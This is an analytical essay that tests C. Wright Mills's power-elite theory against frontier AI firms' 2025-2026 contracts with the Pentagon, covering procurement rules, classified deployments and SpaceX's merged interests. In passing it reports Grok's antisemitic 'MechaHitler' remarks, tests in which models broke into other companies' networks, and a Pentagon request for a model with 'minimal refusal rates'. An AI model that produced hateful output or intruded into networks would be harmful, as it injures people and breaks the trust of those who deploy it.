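# Frontier AI firms, the military and the state as a power elite

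## What C. Wright Mills meant by a power elite and how to test for one

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills used the term "power elite" for the leaders of the country's largest corporations, its armed forces and the executive branch. He argued that these groups had come to overlap, that they shared interests, and that together they made the major national decisions, above all those on war and peace. His book started a long argument among sociologists and political scientists over who governs the United States and what would count as evidence.

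Seventy years later, Mills's argument can be tested on frontier AI firms, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Between 2024 and 2026 such firms signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War). Technology executives became Army Reserve officers, former security officials joined AI firms, and technology investors and executives took government posts. In the same period the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and companies and officials argued over who decides when a powerful model may be released. Some of this looks much like what Mills described, though at first sight the break with Anthropic does not. Whether the term "power elite" fits depends on what Mills claimed, which was more specific and more guarded than the phrase now suggests.

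### The command posts and the middle levels

Mills called the top positions in the three institutions "command posts", and he identified the elite by the posts they held. He defined the powerful as those "able to realize their will, even if others resist it", and he thought nobody could do that for long without commanding a large organisation. He wrote that the hundred most powerful men in America would be powerless without their positions, staffs and money. His theory therefore doesn't assume that the powerful are exceptionally talented or wicked, since a new chairman or general inherits the power with the office.

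All three institutions had grown enormously. Two or three hundred giant corporations had replaced an economy of small producers. A weak federal centre had become a large executive establishment involved in most of American life. The military, once small and distrusted, had become the biggest and most expensive part of government. Because of this growth, decisions in one institution now affected the others. A handful of corporate decisions could upset military plans, and a military programme could set the level of economic activity. Mills concluded that the people at the top would either coordinate their decisions or fall into a "commanding indecision".

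Mills avoided the term "ruling class" because it already contains the theory that an economic class rules politically, and because it leaves out the military. He thought that political and military leaders often had a noticeable degree of autonomy, and that the largest decisions came out of uneasy coalitions among the economic, political and military elites. According to the sociologist G. William Domhoff, Marxists criticised *The Power Elite* as vigorously as liberals and conservatives did, partly because it did not start from class struggle.

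Mills argued that the Second World War, which in his view never quite ended, drew together the leaders of America's corporations, military and government. In the 1930s the government's main business was the slump, and politicians handled it by bargaining among farmers, unions and employers. From 1939 attention moved abroad. The United States had a century and a half of practice at domestic bargaining but very little democratic machinery for foreign affairs, and Mills thought the power elite grew in that vacuum. Corporate executives moved into government to run the war economy and worked beside the officers who were spending the money. These ties continued after the war because the threat now seemed permanent. The result was at once "a permanent-war economy and a private-corporation economy", in which generals and corporations depended on each other as buyers and suppliers. Mills thought the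 military gained most from this and professional politicians lost most.

Two further conditions helped. The country had no strong, politically neutral civil service to supply expertise, so outsiders from business and the armed forces supplied it instead. Secrecy also spread over large areas of policy, which kept both Congress and the public out of the discussion. In a lecture he drafted in 1957, Mills added that leaders had made many of the great decisions, especially international ones, without needing to persuade the public.

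Mills placed most of what newspapers report as politics below the elite, at the "middle levels" of power, which include Congress, the ordinary pressure groups and the many state and regional interests. He accepted that groups check and balance one another there, but complained that political scientists had studied this level, found a balance, and taken it for the whole system. In his account, when members of the elite need a bill, they press for it at this level under the polite name of "liaison work". Below the middle levels he placed a public that was turning into a mass, in which far fewer people express opinions than receive them.

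Mills's idea of middle levels is useful because a fight in Congress does not refute his theory unless it settled something major. But anyone who classes every question Congress wins as "middle level" makes the theory true by definition. The only way to avoid this is to decide which questions are major before looking at who won them.

### What holds the elite together

Mills gave three grounds for thinking that these leaders formed something like a unit, and he insisted that no single one was enough. The most important is that their institutions' interests converge. A general and a weapons manufacturer can want the same budget whether or not they like each other. Mills wrote that the elite "is frequently in some tension" and comes together only at certain points and in moments of crisis. Which group leads depends on what the leaders see as the tasks of the period. In the 1950s they saw these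 as defence and foreign affairs, so the military led.

Mills also based his case for a power elite on its members' similar backgrounds and careers. The men he studied came mostly from the upper third of the income and occupational scale. They were predominantly Protestant, urban and native-born, nearly all had been to college, and a substantial share had attended Ivy League schools. But he warned at some length against inferring policy from these backgrounds, since a rich man may speak for the poor and a self-made man may work hard to protect inherited wealth. He gave more weight to how a circle chooses and promotes its members, because people who rise by meeting the same standards tend to become alike, wherever they started.

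Movement between top posts makes the people who hold them more alike. Mills's best example was Charles Erwin Wilson, who went from head of General Motors to Secretary of Defense. When such a man is appointed, public attention focuses on whether he will sell his shares. Mills considered the sale "merely a purifying ritual", since the man keeps his friends, his training and his sense of what is normal. He also noticed that these moves encourage more of the same. A corporation that deals with the state benefits from promoting someone who has worked for the state, and politicians who depend on corporations likewise have reason to appoint someone with corporate experience. He expected people to move most often where interests already meet, between a regulator and its industry or between a contracting agency and its contractors.

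Mills's inner core consisted of people who had held commanding roles in more than one of the three hierarchies, and the go-betweens who connected them. He considered corporate lawyers and investment bankers much more important go-betweens than the official trade associations. James Forrestal and several others moved into political and military circles from a single investment house, Dillon, Read. Mills also described a fringe of people around the core who took no part in a given decision but whose likely reaction the decision-makers always considered.

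The remaining ground is deliberate coordination, which Mills treated more carefully than many of his later admirers did. He thought members of the elite had certainly "planned and plotted", but that no plot had created the elite. Wars and growing institutions created opportunities, and the people in the command posts used them, often for different reasons and with results none of them foresaw. Newcomers then took the arrangement for granted. The elite mostly worked through existing organisations, but its members set up new ones where they were missing. Mills's example was the National Security Council, where presidents weigh military and political advice together. A researcher can therefore support Mills's account without finding a secret meeting. Showing that the leaders are sincere does not refute it, because Mills assumed they were honourable men and asked whose code of honour they followed.

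Mills is less cautious in one passage. Because so much happens in secret, he wrote, there is reason to suspect that the elite is not altogether "surfaced", though the same secrecy means there is no proof. If a lack of visible evidence can support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

### Dahl's procedure and the reply to it

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), went straight for this weakness. A theory of a hidden elite, he pointed out, can survive any finding. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, its defender says that other leaders stand behind them. If those do not rule either, there must be a further group behind them, and so on without end. Dahl's remedy was a procedure that could give the answer no:

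1. Name the group, precisely enough that an outsider can tell who belongs to it and who does not.
2. Take a fair sample of key political decisions on which the group's preferences conflict with those of other groups.
3. See whether the group's preferences regularly win.

Each step rules out a common mistake. A name such as "Silicon Valley" fails the first step because it is so loose that almost any winner can be counted as a member afterwards. The test requires conflict because a group that gets what everybody wanted has not shown any power. The group must win "regularly" because it may dominate one subject and have no influence on another, so a single victory, however large, does not make it a ruling elite. Dahl found it astounding that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, a sociologist who had described a similar elite in Atlanta, had seriously examined "an array of specific cases". He was largely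 right about the facts. Domhoff, in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science* (2007), defends Mills on most points but concedes that Mills in effect assumed the elite was powerful because it ran such large and well-placed organisations.

Dahl did such a study himself in New Haven, Connecticut. As the political scientist David Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl looked at decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' choice of candidates. He considered the people who successfully started proposals in each area to be the most influential. These were different people in each area, so he concluded that power in the city was plural.

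The New Haven study also shows how much evidence the procedure requires. Domhoff re-examined the city using Dahl's own interviews, which Dahl had lent him, and documents that had not been available at the time. He concluded, contrary to Dahl, that landowners and others with a stake in growth had dominated. The papers of the mayor and his chief aide, which opened to researchers only some forty years after the events, showed that Yale University had played a larger part in securing federal money than even Domhoff had supposed. Domhoff argues that one can seldom reconstruct a decision with confidence until archives open or participants talk, partly because politicians work so hard to claim credit and hide defeats. The same difficulty applies fully to Pentagon decisions that are only a year or two old, many of them classified.

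Domhoff combines several imperfect indicators of power: who has most of what people value, who fills the important positions, who wins contests, and whom well-placed observers believe to be powerful. Mills had relied on the first two. Dahl's followers replied that unequal wealth might be partly accidental and that people in high positions might be figureheads. Domhoff finds it implausible that somebody else was secretly deciding for the many corporate leaders who have sat in cabinets, which seems fair. The figurehead argument is also a little awkward for Dahl's followers because it implies that someone holds power behind the scenes, and Dahl had ruled out that kind of claim.

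In 1962 the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz raised a deeper objection, that both camps had chosen methods that settled the answer in advance. Dahl, they argued, looked only at proposals that reached the point of decision. But a group can also exercise power by keeping a proposal from getting that far, for instance by using procedure or by appealing to local values that make the question seem improper. They called this second face of power "nondecision-making". A researcher who studies only open contests will miss it, and may find that many different groups win on questions that never threatened anyone important. Mills had made a related point in his first chapter, where he counted powerful people's failure to act as an act.

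Researchers cannot observe something that did not happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that Bachrach and Baratz failed to distinguish between someone quietly blocking a question and the general bias of a political system keeping anyone from raising it. It adds that their approach does little to help empirical research. Baldwin defends Dahl by noting that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures of influence in the New Haven study, and that Dahl had been writing about control of the agenda since 1953.

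Both sides have a point, and a modest rule resolves most of the difficulty. A nondecision counts as evidence when someone with standing raised the question and an identifiable person or body then kept it from a decision, but silence alone does not count. For example, an amendment that a committee chairman refuses to bring to a vote would qualify.

### Ties between people and control over decisions

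Much writing about business and government does not distinguish between two kinds of personal tie, the interlock and the revolving door. An interlock exists when one person holds senior positions in two organisations at the same time. The classic examples are on corporate boards. Mills cites a count that, around the turn of the twentieth century, the banking interests of J. P. Morgan held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. Such ties between large companies have since become less common. A revolving door is the movement of people from posts in government to posts in the firms that sell to it or are subject to its rules, or the reverse. Someone in an interlock owes duties to two organisations at once and can carry information between them while a decision is still open. Someone who has gone through the revolving door brings friendships, knowledge and habits of mind from the old post, and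 an official who hopes to join a firm may start trying to please it while still in government.

Neither an interlock nor the revolving door amounts to control over a decision. Suppose two software companies, Alder and Birch, want the same Pentagon contract. Alder's vice-president also sits on a Pentagon advisory board, which is an interlock. Its head of sales ran a Pentagon purchasing office until last spring, which is the revolving door. If a purchasing officer who has met neither executive compares the bids and picks Birch, Alder's ties achieved nothing. If she picks Alder because it was cheaper, the ties still don't explain why it won.

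Now suppose that Reyes's board writes the technical requirement and includes a feature only Alder sells, and that the purchasing officer objects but loses. The tie has then changed the outcome despite the officer's resistance. Alder could also have control without any tie to officials if it were the only company able to do the work, because it could then name its price. Finally, suppose an official had asked whether the Pentagon should buy such software at all, and Reyes had kept the question off the board's agenda. That would be the most important use of power in this example, but the record of bids would not show it.

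Sociologists use the positional method to study who holds which posts, and the decisional method to study who wins when decisions are made. The textbook chapter *Theories of Power and Society* gives the usual summary of Mills, in which generals retire into corporations, executives join the cabinet, and this circulation helps to secure the elite's dominance. Because positions are public and easy to count, the circulation is easy to document, but the claim of dominance needs separate evidence. Domhoff remarks that Mills had already accepted that careers do not translate directly into policy, and that the pluralists only insisted on this more strongly.

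### Four tests, and what the rival accounts predict

Mills's grounds, together with the arguments of his critics, give four tests for the AI cases.

Shared or exchanged posts are the easiest to establish, because the evidence is names, dates and ranks. The posts have to be command posts or close to them, since Mills's argument doesn't cover a retired major working in a sales department. Movement in both directions is stronger evidence than movement in one.

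Testing for converging interests takes more care, because every sale benefits both buyer and seller without making them an elite. The interests of a firm and the Pentagon have to converge on matters beyond a single sale, such as the size of military budgets, the rules that govern the industry or the definition of the foreign threat. The two should also keep agreeing when doing so requires one of them to give something up.

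A common outlook is the hardest of the four to establish. Mills meant people who would judge a new situation alike without consulting each other, and who had come to see political and economic questions in military terms. Public statements are weak evidence of this, because a company that hopes for a contract has good reason to adopt its customer's language. Views that people held before they could profit from them, or that they keep against their own interests, are stronger evidence.

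The most important test is whether the group makes joint decisions on major questions with little outside check, because a group could pass the other three tests and still be only a set of well-connected acquaintances. Here, Dahl's procedure is to name the decision and the people who made it, find out who wanted something else, and see who prevailed. Researchers also have to ask whether Congress, a court, a rival firm or public pressure could have stopped the decision, and whether anyone with standing tried to raise an alternative and failed to get a hearing.

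The AI cases are not a fair sample in Dahl's sense. They involve contracts, appointments and regulation, where Mills expected the ties among corporate, military and political leaders to be closest, so a power elite should be easier to find there than almost anywhere else. Finding such ties is therefore only weak evidence for the theory, and failing to find joint control would matter more.

Pluralism is one of three accounts that compete with Mills's. It holds that power is spread among competing groups, none of which wins on every important question. Pluralists accept that inequality exists. Michael Biggs's Oxford lecture slides, *Political elites* (2024), summarize Dahl's position as "dispersed inequalities", with different coalitions prevailing on different issues. According to John Manley's critical account in *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), pluralists themselves use the word "noncumulative",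 meaning that a group may be rich and still lack votes or public standing. Mills held the opposite, that wealth, power and prestige each make the others easier to get.

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the firms it buys from or regulates. State command means that the government compels firms to serve its ends. In both cases one side serves the other, whereas the members of a power elite are partners, though they quarrel.

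Mills believed that something close to capture and something close to pluralism had each described the United States at different times. Between the Civil War and the First World War, he wrote, business raided a weak government and bought senators and judges. In the 1930s, farm, labour and business groups pressed against one another, and none could use the government for its own ends for long. He identified no comparable period of state command, and he dismissed as too simple the view that politicians run the whole system. An account can therefore be true of one period and not another, and one may fit contracts while another fits the release of models.

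| | Power elite | Pluralism | Capture | State command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Senior people move both ways or hold posts on both sides | Rival firms and critics have ties of their own | People from the firms fill the offices that buy from or regulate them | Officials draw company staff into public service on the state's terms |
| Interests | Leaders' interests meet on the major questions | Interests meet on some questions and clash on others | Officials treat the firms' interests as the public's | Firms bear costs for ends they did not choose |
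| Outlook | Leaders share one, across all three institutions | Several compete, inside the industry as well as outside it | Officials learn theirs from the firms | Firms profess the government's, willingly or not |
| Who wins a conflict | The leaders together, against outsiders | Different groups on different issues | The firms | The government |

The last row best distinguishes the four accounts. All four fit equally well when a company wants to sell, a general wants to buy and the president approves, so even a long list of such agreements would not favour any of them. To tell the accounts apart, we need cases in which somebody with real power refused.

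## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI firms, 2025–2026

The Pentagon and the frontier AI firms mostly agreed with each other in these two years, and agreement alone is not evidence for Mills's account over its rivals. The contracts still matter for his argument because they set the terms of the two sides' dealings and affect how much each comes to depend on the other. There were also a few objections to the terms.

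### Four agreements worth up to $200 million each

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. CDAO (2025) announced all four on July 14, although the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) had listed OpenAI's a month earlier. The firms were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time.

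The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). When DefenseScoop asked how CDAO had vetted the four models for safety before the awards, a defence official described the purpose of the awards but not the vetting. The question was fair because xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently made a series of racist and antisemitic comments, in one of which it called itself "MechaHitler".

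A contract's ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay, and the Pentagon is not committed to spending that much. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon set aside $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, the company through which xAI took its award, when the agreements were signed. It set aside the same amount for OpenAI. The four agreements therefore began with about $8 million committed, one per cent of their combined $800 million ceiling.

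HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's total as $1,999,999 at the end of March 2026, after nine months and an extension to June 2027. The total had risen by one dollar. The claim that each firm "received $200 million" may therefore be too high by a factor of a hundred. The true figure could be higher than the one listed, because the Pentagon publishes such data about three months late and payments for classified work may be recorded elsewhere.

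### What the released papers contain

Much more about these agreements became public in September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The article describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover all four 2025 agreements and some later amendments. Officials had blacked out large parts of many of the documents and had released only one contract for deployment to classified networks, OpenAI's. The Intercept was still waiting for the other firms' equivalents.

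Under the agreements, the firms build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" throughout the armed forces. This scope includes combat, automated decisions, intelligence and logistics, and seems to cover everything the Pentagon does. Any real limit on use would have to come from other clauses or from the tasks the Pentagon sets later, and the deletions make it hard to tell how restrictive these are.

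All four agreements also contain an "information sharing" provision under which information flows in both directions, which goes well beyond delivering software. CDAO had hinted at this in its announcement, which presented the awards partly as a way for the companies to learn what the military needs. Biddle reads the papers as evidence that the Pentagon expected the firms to influence how it uses their technology. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher he interviewed, went further and described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. "Lockstep" seems too strong for what a contract can establish, since any joint development project puts the supplier's engineers beside the customer's staff. Biddle's narrower point is better supported, and the influence he describes is unusual for a military supplier. A truck manufacturer, for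 example, does not normally help the army decide how to use trucks.

Under the agreements, the firms also predict the dangers that their own future models might bring. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reproduces a passage under which they supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors to do the work. She also points out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during tests, which weakens the case for relying on those firms to judge risk. However, the firms see their unreleased models first, so the Pentagon would know less if it never asked them. If it asks nobody else, though, a seller would be defining the problems that its customer worries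 about.

The clause that attracted the most attention concerns refusals. AI firms train their models to decline some requests, such as help with building a weapon, but the models may also decline legitimate military work. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also denies that the final agreement includes it.

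There are reasons to doubt them. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and nobody had marked this one as a draft. OpenAI and the government had signed a separate paper on February 6, 2026, accepting an expanded P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the executed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Officials heavily redacted the document, so the rest of its text cannot show whether it was the executed version.

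Nobody disputes that the Pentagon made the request. If OpenAI's account is right, the firm got its way in a small conflict, which counts against any simple picture of the state commanding firms. But if the released version is final, the Pentagon got its way. Either way, they bargained over how readily a military AI system should refuse requests, and the public learned of it seven months later through a lawsuit.

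### How an other transaction agreement works

All four awards took the form of an "other transaction agreement", a name that tells the reader only what the thing is not. It is not a standard federal contract. NASA used the form in the 1950s, and Congress first gave the power to a defence agency in 1989, for research. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, explains the current rules, and the journalist Bernice Yeung traces how technology firms came to like them in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. A typical agreement for software goes like this:

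1. The Pentagon publishes a problem, often without a detailed specification. Companies pitch their answers in short papers, slides and video demonstrations, and the Pentagon may choose several of them.
2. Officials check that the project meets one of four legal conditions. Nearly always it is that a "nontraditional" defence contractor takes a significant part. Otherwise, the significant participants must all be small or nontraditional firms, industry must share the cost, or a senior official must approve the project as exceptional.
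3. The two sides negotiate terms from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper".
4. The firm builds the prototype.
5. If the prototype succeeds, and the firm originally won the work in a competition, the Pentagon may give it the production work without holding another one.

"Nontraditional" is a generous category. Microsoft counts as nontraditional, although the Pentagon committed $1.7 billion to it through such agreements between 2021 and 2024.

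These agreements are negotiated from a blank sheet instead of under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs ordinary federal purchases. The Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act do not apply either. A firm therefore does not have to build a special accounting system to justify its prices to the government, and it can negotiate who owns the data and intellectual property. GAO has found that these requirements kept some companies away from defence work, but also that dropping them reduces accountability and transparency, including officials' ability to see what a contractor's work costs.

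Technology companies complained of a "valley of death" between a successful prototype and a contract large enough to sustain them. An amendment of fewer than 150 words in the 2016 defence authorisation act let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without a second competition. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist at the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office, noticed the passage and built the office's purchasing around it. A firm that wins the prototype contract can now avoid the stage at which rivals normally get another chance and losing bidders can file protests that hold up the award. It is unclear how far a court can review an award made without that competition.

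HigherGov lists OpenAI's 2025 agreement as competed, so OpenAI could qualify for follow-on work without another competition. But the Pentagon doesn't always use its power to skip that step. GAO looked at 18 weapon programmes that had used these agreements for prototypes and found only two that planned to use the power. Ten were moving to standard contracts, partly because officials wanted a better view of costs. The sample is not representative, and missiles and satellites are a poor guide to AI. One of the two programmes that planned to skip a competition was a software project, and officials thought the approach suited it because it was software.

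The line between prototype and product is also hard to see with an AI model. A missile prototype has to go into production before it matters in a war, whereas a model on a military network is already in use. As Anthropic's case below shows, the armed forces can come to rely on a model that is still officially a prototype.

### Speed and sweetheart deals

Yeung reports that the Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. By GAO's count, the money rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Most of that increase had come by 2021, when the total included $3.4 billion for a Covid vaccine. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these agreements the default for software, and in April President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer them for purchases generally. According to GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial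 Solutions Opening Use*, Hegseth's order had mixed results across the department in its first two quarters.

Defenders of the change argue that the Pentagon is in a weak position as a customer. It can dictate how a deal works when it is the only buyer, as with aircraft carriers, but in commercial software it is "not even an important minority buyer", as Dailey put it, and a company with better customers can decline its business. Delay also does more harm when the product changes every few months. Space Force officials told GAO that the flexible procedure cut two or three months from a selection process that they had expected to take five. Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director who is now at the weapons company Anduril, describes soldiers juggling a dozen chat windows and copying information by hand from one machine to another. If slow buying leaves people working like that in a war,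 some will die because of it. Hegseth says openly that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged these agreements in some cases, but he told Yeung that they are the perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. He sees a risk of corruption, and also a more ordinary risk that a poorly written contract will leave the government unable to hold the firm to its performance. Kendall and the defenders are describing the same feature, since the rules that slow officials down also let outsiders catch corruption.

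The Pentagon's records are too poor for defenders to show that speed has delivered more equipment, or for critics to show how much it has wasted. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many of these agreements it had, what they were worth or which had gone into production. GAO found much the same in 2025. The Pentagon had told Congress of 48 standard production contracts that grew out of prototypes, but only seven were standard production contracts. It also could not work out how much of $59 billion had reached the nontraditional firms that the method is meant to attract. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to improve the data.

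Nothing public suggests that the four awards of 2025 were sweetheart deals. The Pentagon gave four fierce competitors identical ceilings and first payments, which favouritism would not usually produce. The history of the rules does show that the firms and the Pentagon share an interest beyond any single sale. Palantir, a data company with large military contracts, asked a Senate subcommittee in 2023 to make the Pentagon more comfortable with this kind of agreement, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz promoted such agreements in 2025. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute critical of the trend, argues that industry leaders now help shape the purchase, testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake.

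But the pressure also came from within the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained in September 2001 that its rules drove businesses away, and Ash Carter, one of his successors, opened the Silicon Valley office in 2015. This looks more like two sides wanting the same thing than like firms taking over an agency. Congress also wrote the crucial power into a public law and could repeal it. In Mills's terms, that makes it a decision of the middle levels, though it means they no longer see many later decisions.

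### From an office chatbot to classified networks

The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a portal through which military and civilian staff use commercial AI models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to more than three million people, with Google's Gemini as the first model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the dispute over Anthropic's terms interrupted that plan. The portal holds sensitive but unclassified data, and its version of ChatGPT is for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

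By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, objected that the Pentagon was presenting the amount of use as proof of success. She has a point, since usage figures do not measure whether the answers were right. The number is better evidence of habit, and a tool that a million people are used to having at work is hard to withdraw.

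Classified networks matter more, because intelligence analysts and war planners work on them. Anthropic was the first frontier AI firm to operate on these networks. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, attributes this lead to a partnership with Palantir, which already had approval for classified work. It also reports that American forces were using Anthropic's technology in the war against Iran. In February 2026 xAI told the Pentagon that it would accept "all lawful use" of its models at any level of classification, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work at the end of that month.

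OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. To enforce these limits, OpenAI runs the model only from the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters, and places staff with security clearances alongside users. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

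OpenAI's published contract wording is looser than the list. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. As Warren notes, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen it. The published text does give the directive's date, but in a sentence about testing. OpenAI's stronger argument is the technical one that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, and the company does not supply models to run on such devices. This argument depends on the assumption that no weapon will work through a data link to the cloud.

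On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their deal a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a message in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". So the terms could still change, and how they looked to outsiders seems to have influenced them somewhat.

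The same update mentions a plan that fits Mills's theory more closely than any contract clause does. The Pentagon intended to bring together leaders of the frontier labs, the cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff in a standing working group. Mills expected members of an elite to create new bodies where the existing ones did not serve their purposes. The group would be strong evidence for his theory if it settled real questions about military AI before Congress heard of them, but not if it only exchanged presentations about privacy.

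Google's terms seem to give the company less control over how its AI is used. The source is a Reuters story, republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, about a report that Reuters could not verify. According to that report, the agreement says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, which leaves the final decision to the government, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

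On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements covering two tiers of classified network with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined the list later that day. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies" and gives the agreements' purpose as "lawful operational use". The description of the companies is loose, since Nvidia mainly makes chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are there largely for their cloud services, and Reflection had not publicly released any AI model. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that officials would not give contract values or dates.

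Kendall's warning applies more readily to this list than to the awards of 2025. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, whose investors include a firm in which the president's eldest son is a partner. She also asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were the same. The Pentagon had not provided such details in response to earlier congressional requests, including one she made in March. This falls slightly short of what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, because Warren was asking for information, and no proposal of hers failed to reach a vote. But Congress cannot vote sensibly on terms it has not seen, and it would take a committee majority, not one senator, to force the Pentagon to produce them.

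Some of the firms' employees also objected. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google did not renew its contract. Other companies continued the work. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Both companies still signed classified agreements. OpenAI says that its contract rules out those uses, so its staff may have got part of what they wanted. Google's workers, however, could no longer make the company give up a military contract, as they had in 2018.

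### SpaceX as military contractor and AI developer

SpaceX is on the May list because it now includes xAI. The same company builds rockets and spacecraft for the government and develops one of the models on the Pentagon's networks. According to Fortune (2025), Musk's companies had won more than $38 billion in US government contracts over the years, more than 190 times the ceiling of xAI's agreement.

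These older contracts change how the companies and the government bargain. In June 2025, after Musk criticised Trump's budget bill, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all his companies. Musk suggested that he would retire SpaceX's Dragon capsule, then NASA's main way of getting astronauts to the space station and back. Neither followed through, and in July the Pentagon signed its agreement with xAI. The quarrel showed that each side could badly hurt the other but would have found it hard to do so without hurting itself. Anthropic had no rockets to withhold in its own later dispute with the government.

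If SpaceX refused a Pentagon demand about Grok, it would risk far more money than the AI work could earn, and an official who wanted to drop Grok would risk a dispute with a supplier that the government needs for other things. xAI was the first of the firms to accept "all lawful use", and it was the only frontier lab to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from a limited role for OpenAI. SpaceX's dependence on the government may not be the reason, since Musk had been calling the other labs' approach to safety "woke" and might have accepted the same terms without a rocket business.

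SpaceX has put a military contractor and an AI lab under one management, so Mills would not have needed to prove an interlock between them.

### Whether small sums can create dependence

The sums are very small compared with the Pentagon's budget. Defence leaders asked for $961.6 billion for 2026. The four contract ceilings total $800 million, about 0.08 per cent of that, and the $8 million the Pentagon first committed is less than 0.001 per cent. Yeung made a wider count of nine AI companies that had recent CDAO awards or large stakes in firms that had them. He found about $5.8 billion earmarked for their defence work in one year, still only roughly 0.6 per cent of the budget.

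The money is just as minor for most of the firms. Anthropic says its agreement lasts two years, so it would receive an average of at most $100 million a year.

| | Full ceiling, spread over two years, as a share of annual revenue |
|---|---|
| Google | About 0.025 per cent, since its parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Under 1 per cent each, since both now take in well over $10 billion a year |
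| xAI | The largest share of the four in 2025, when it had much lower sales; it is now part of SpaceX |

The first payment is smaller still. A company with sales of $10 billion a year earns $2 million in under two hours.

The contracts are financially small for both sides, but each side's dependence comes from what it would lose if the other walked away, and a contract's price is a poor guide to that. The law firm Goodwin (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which the Pentagon and other security agencies were using Claude until the end of February 2026. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Claude was still the only frontier model in use on the classified networks in early March, because OpenAI's and xAI's models were not ready. The military was at war and relying on one supplier that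 it could not replace immediately at any price, even though the contract was a tiny expense for it.

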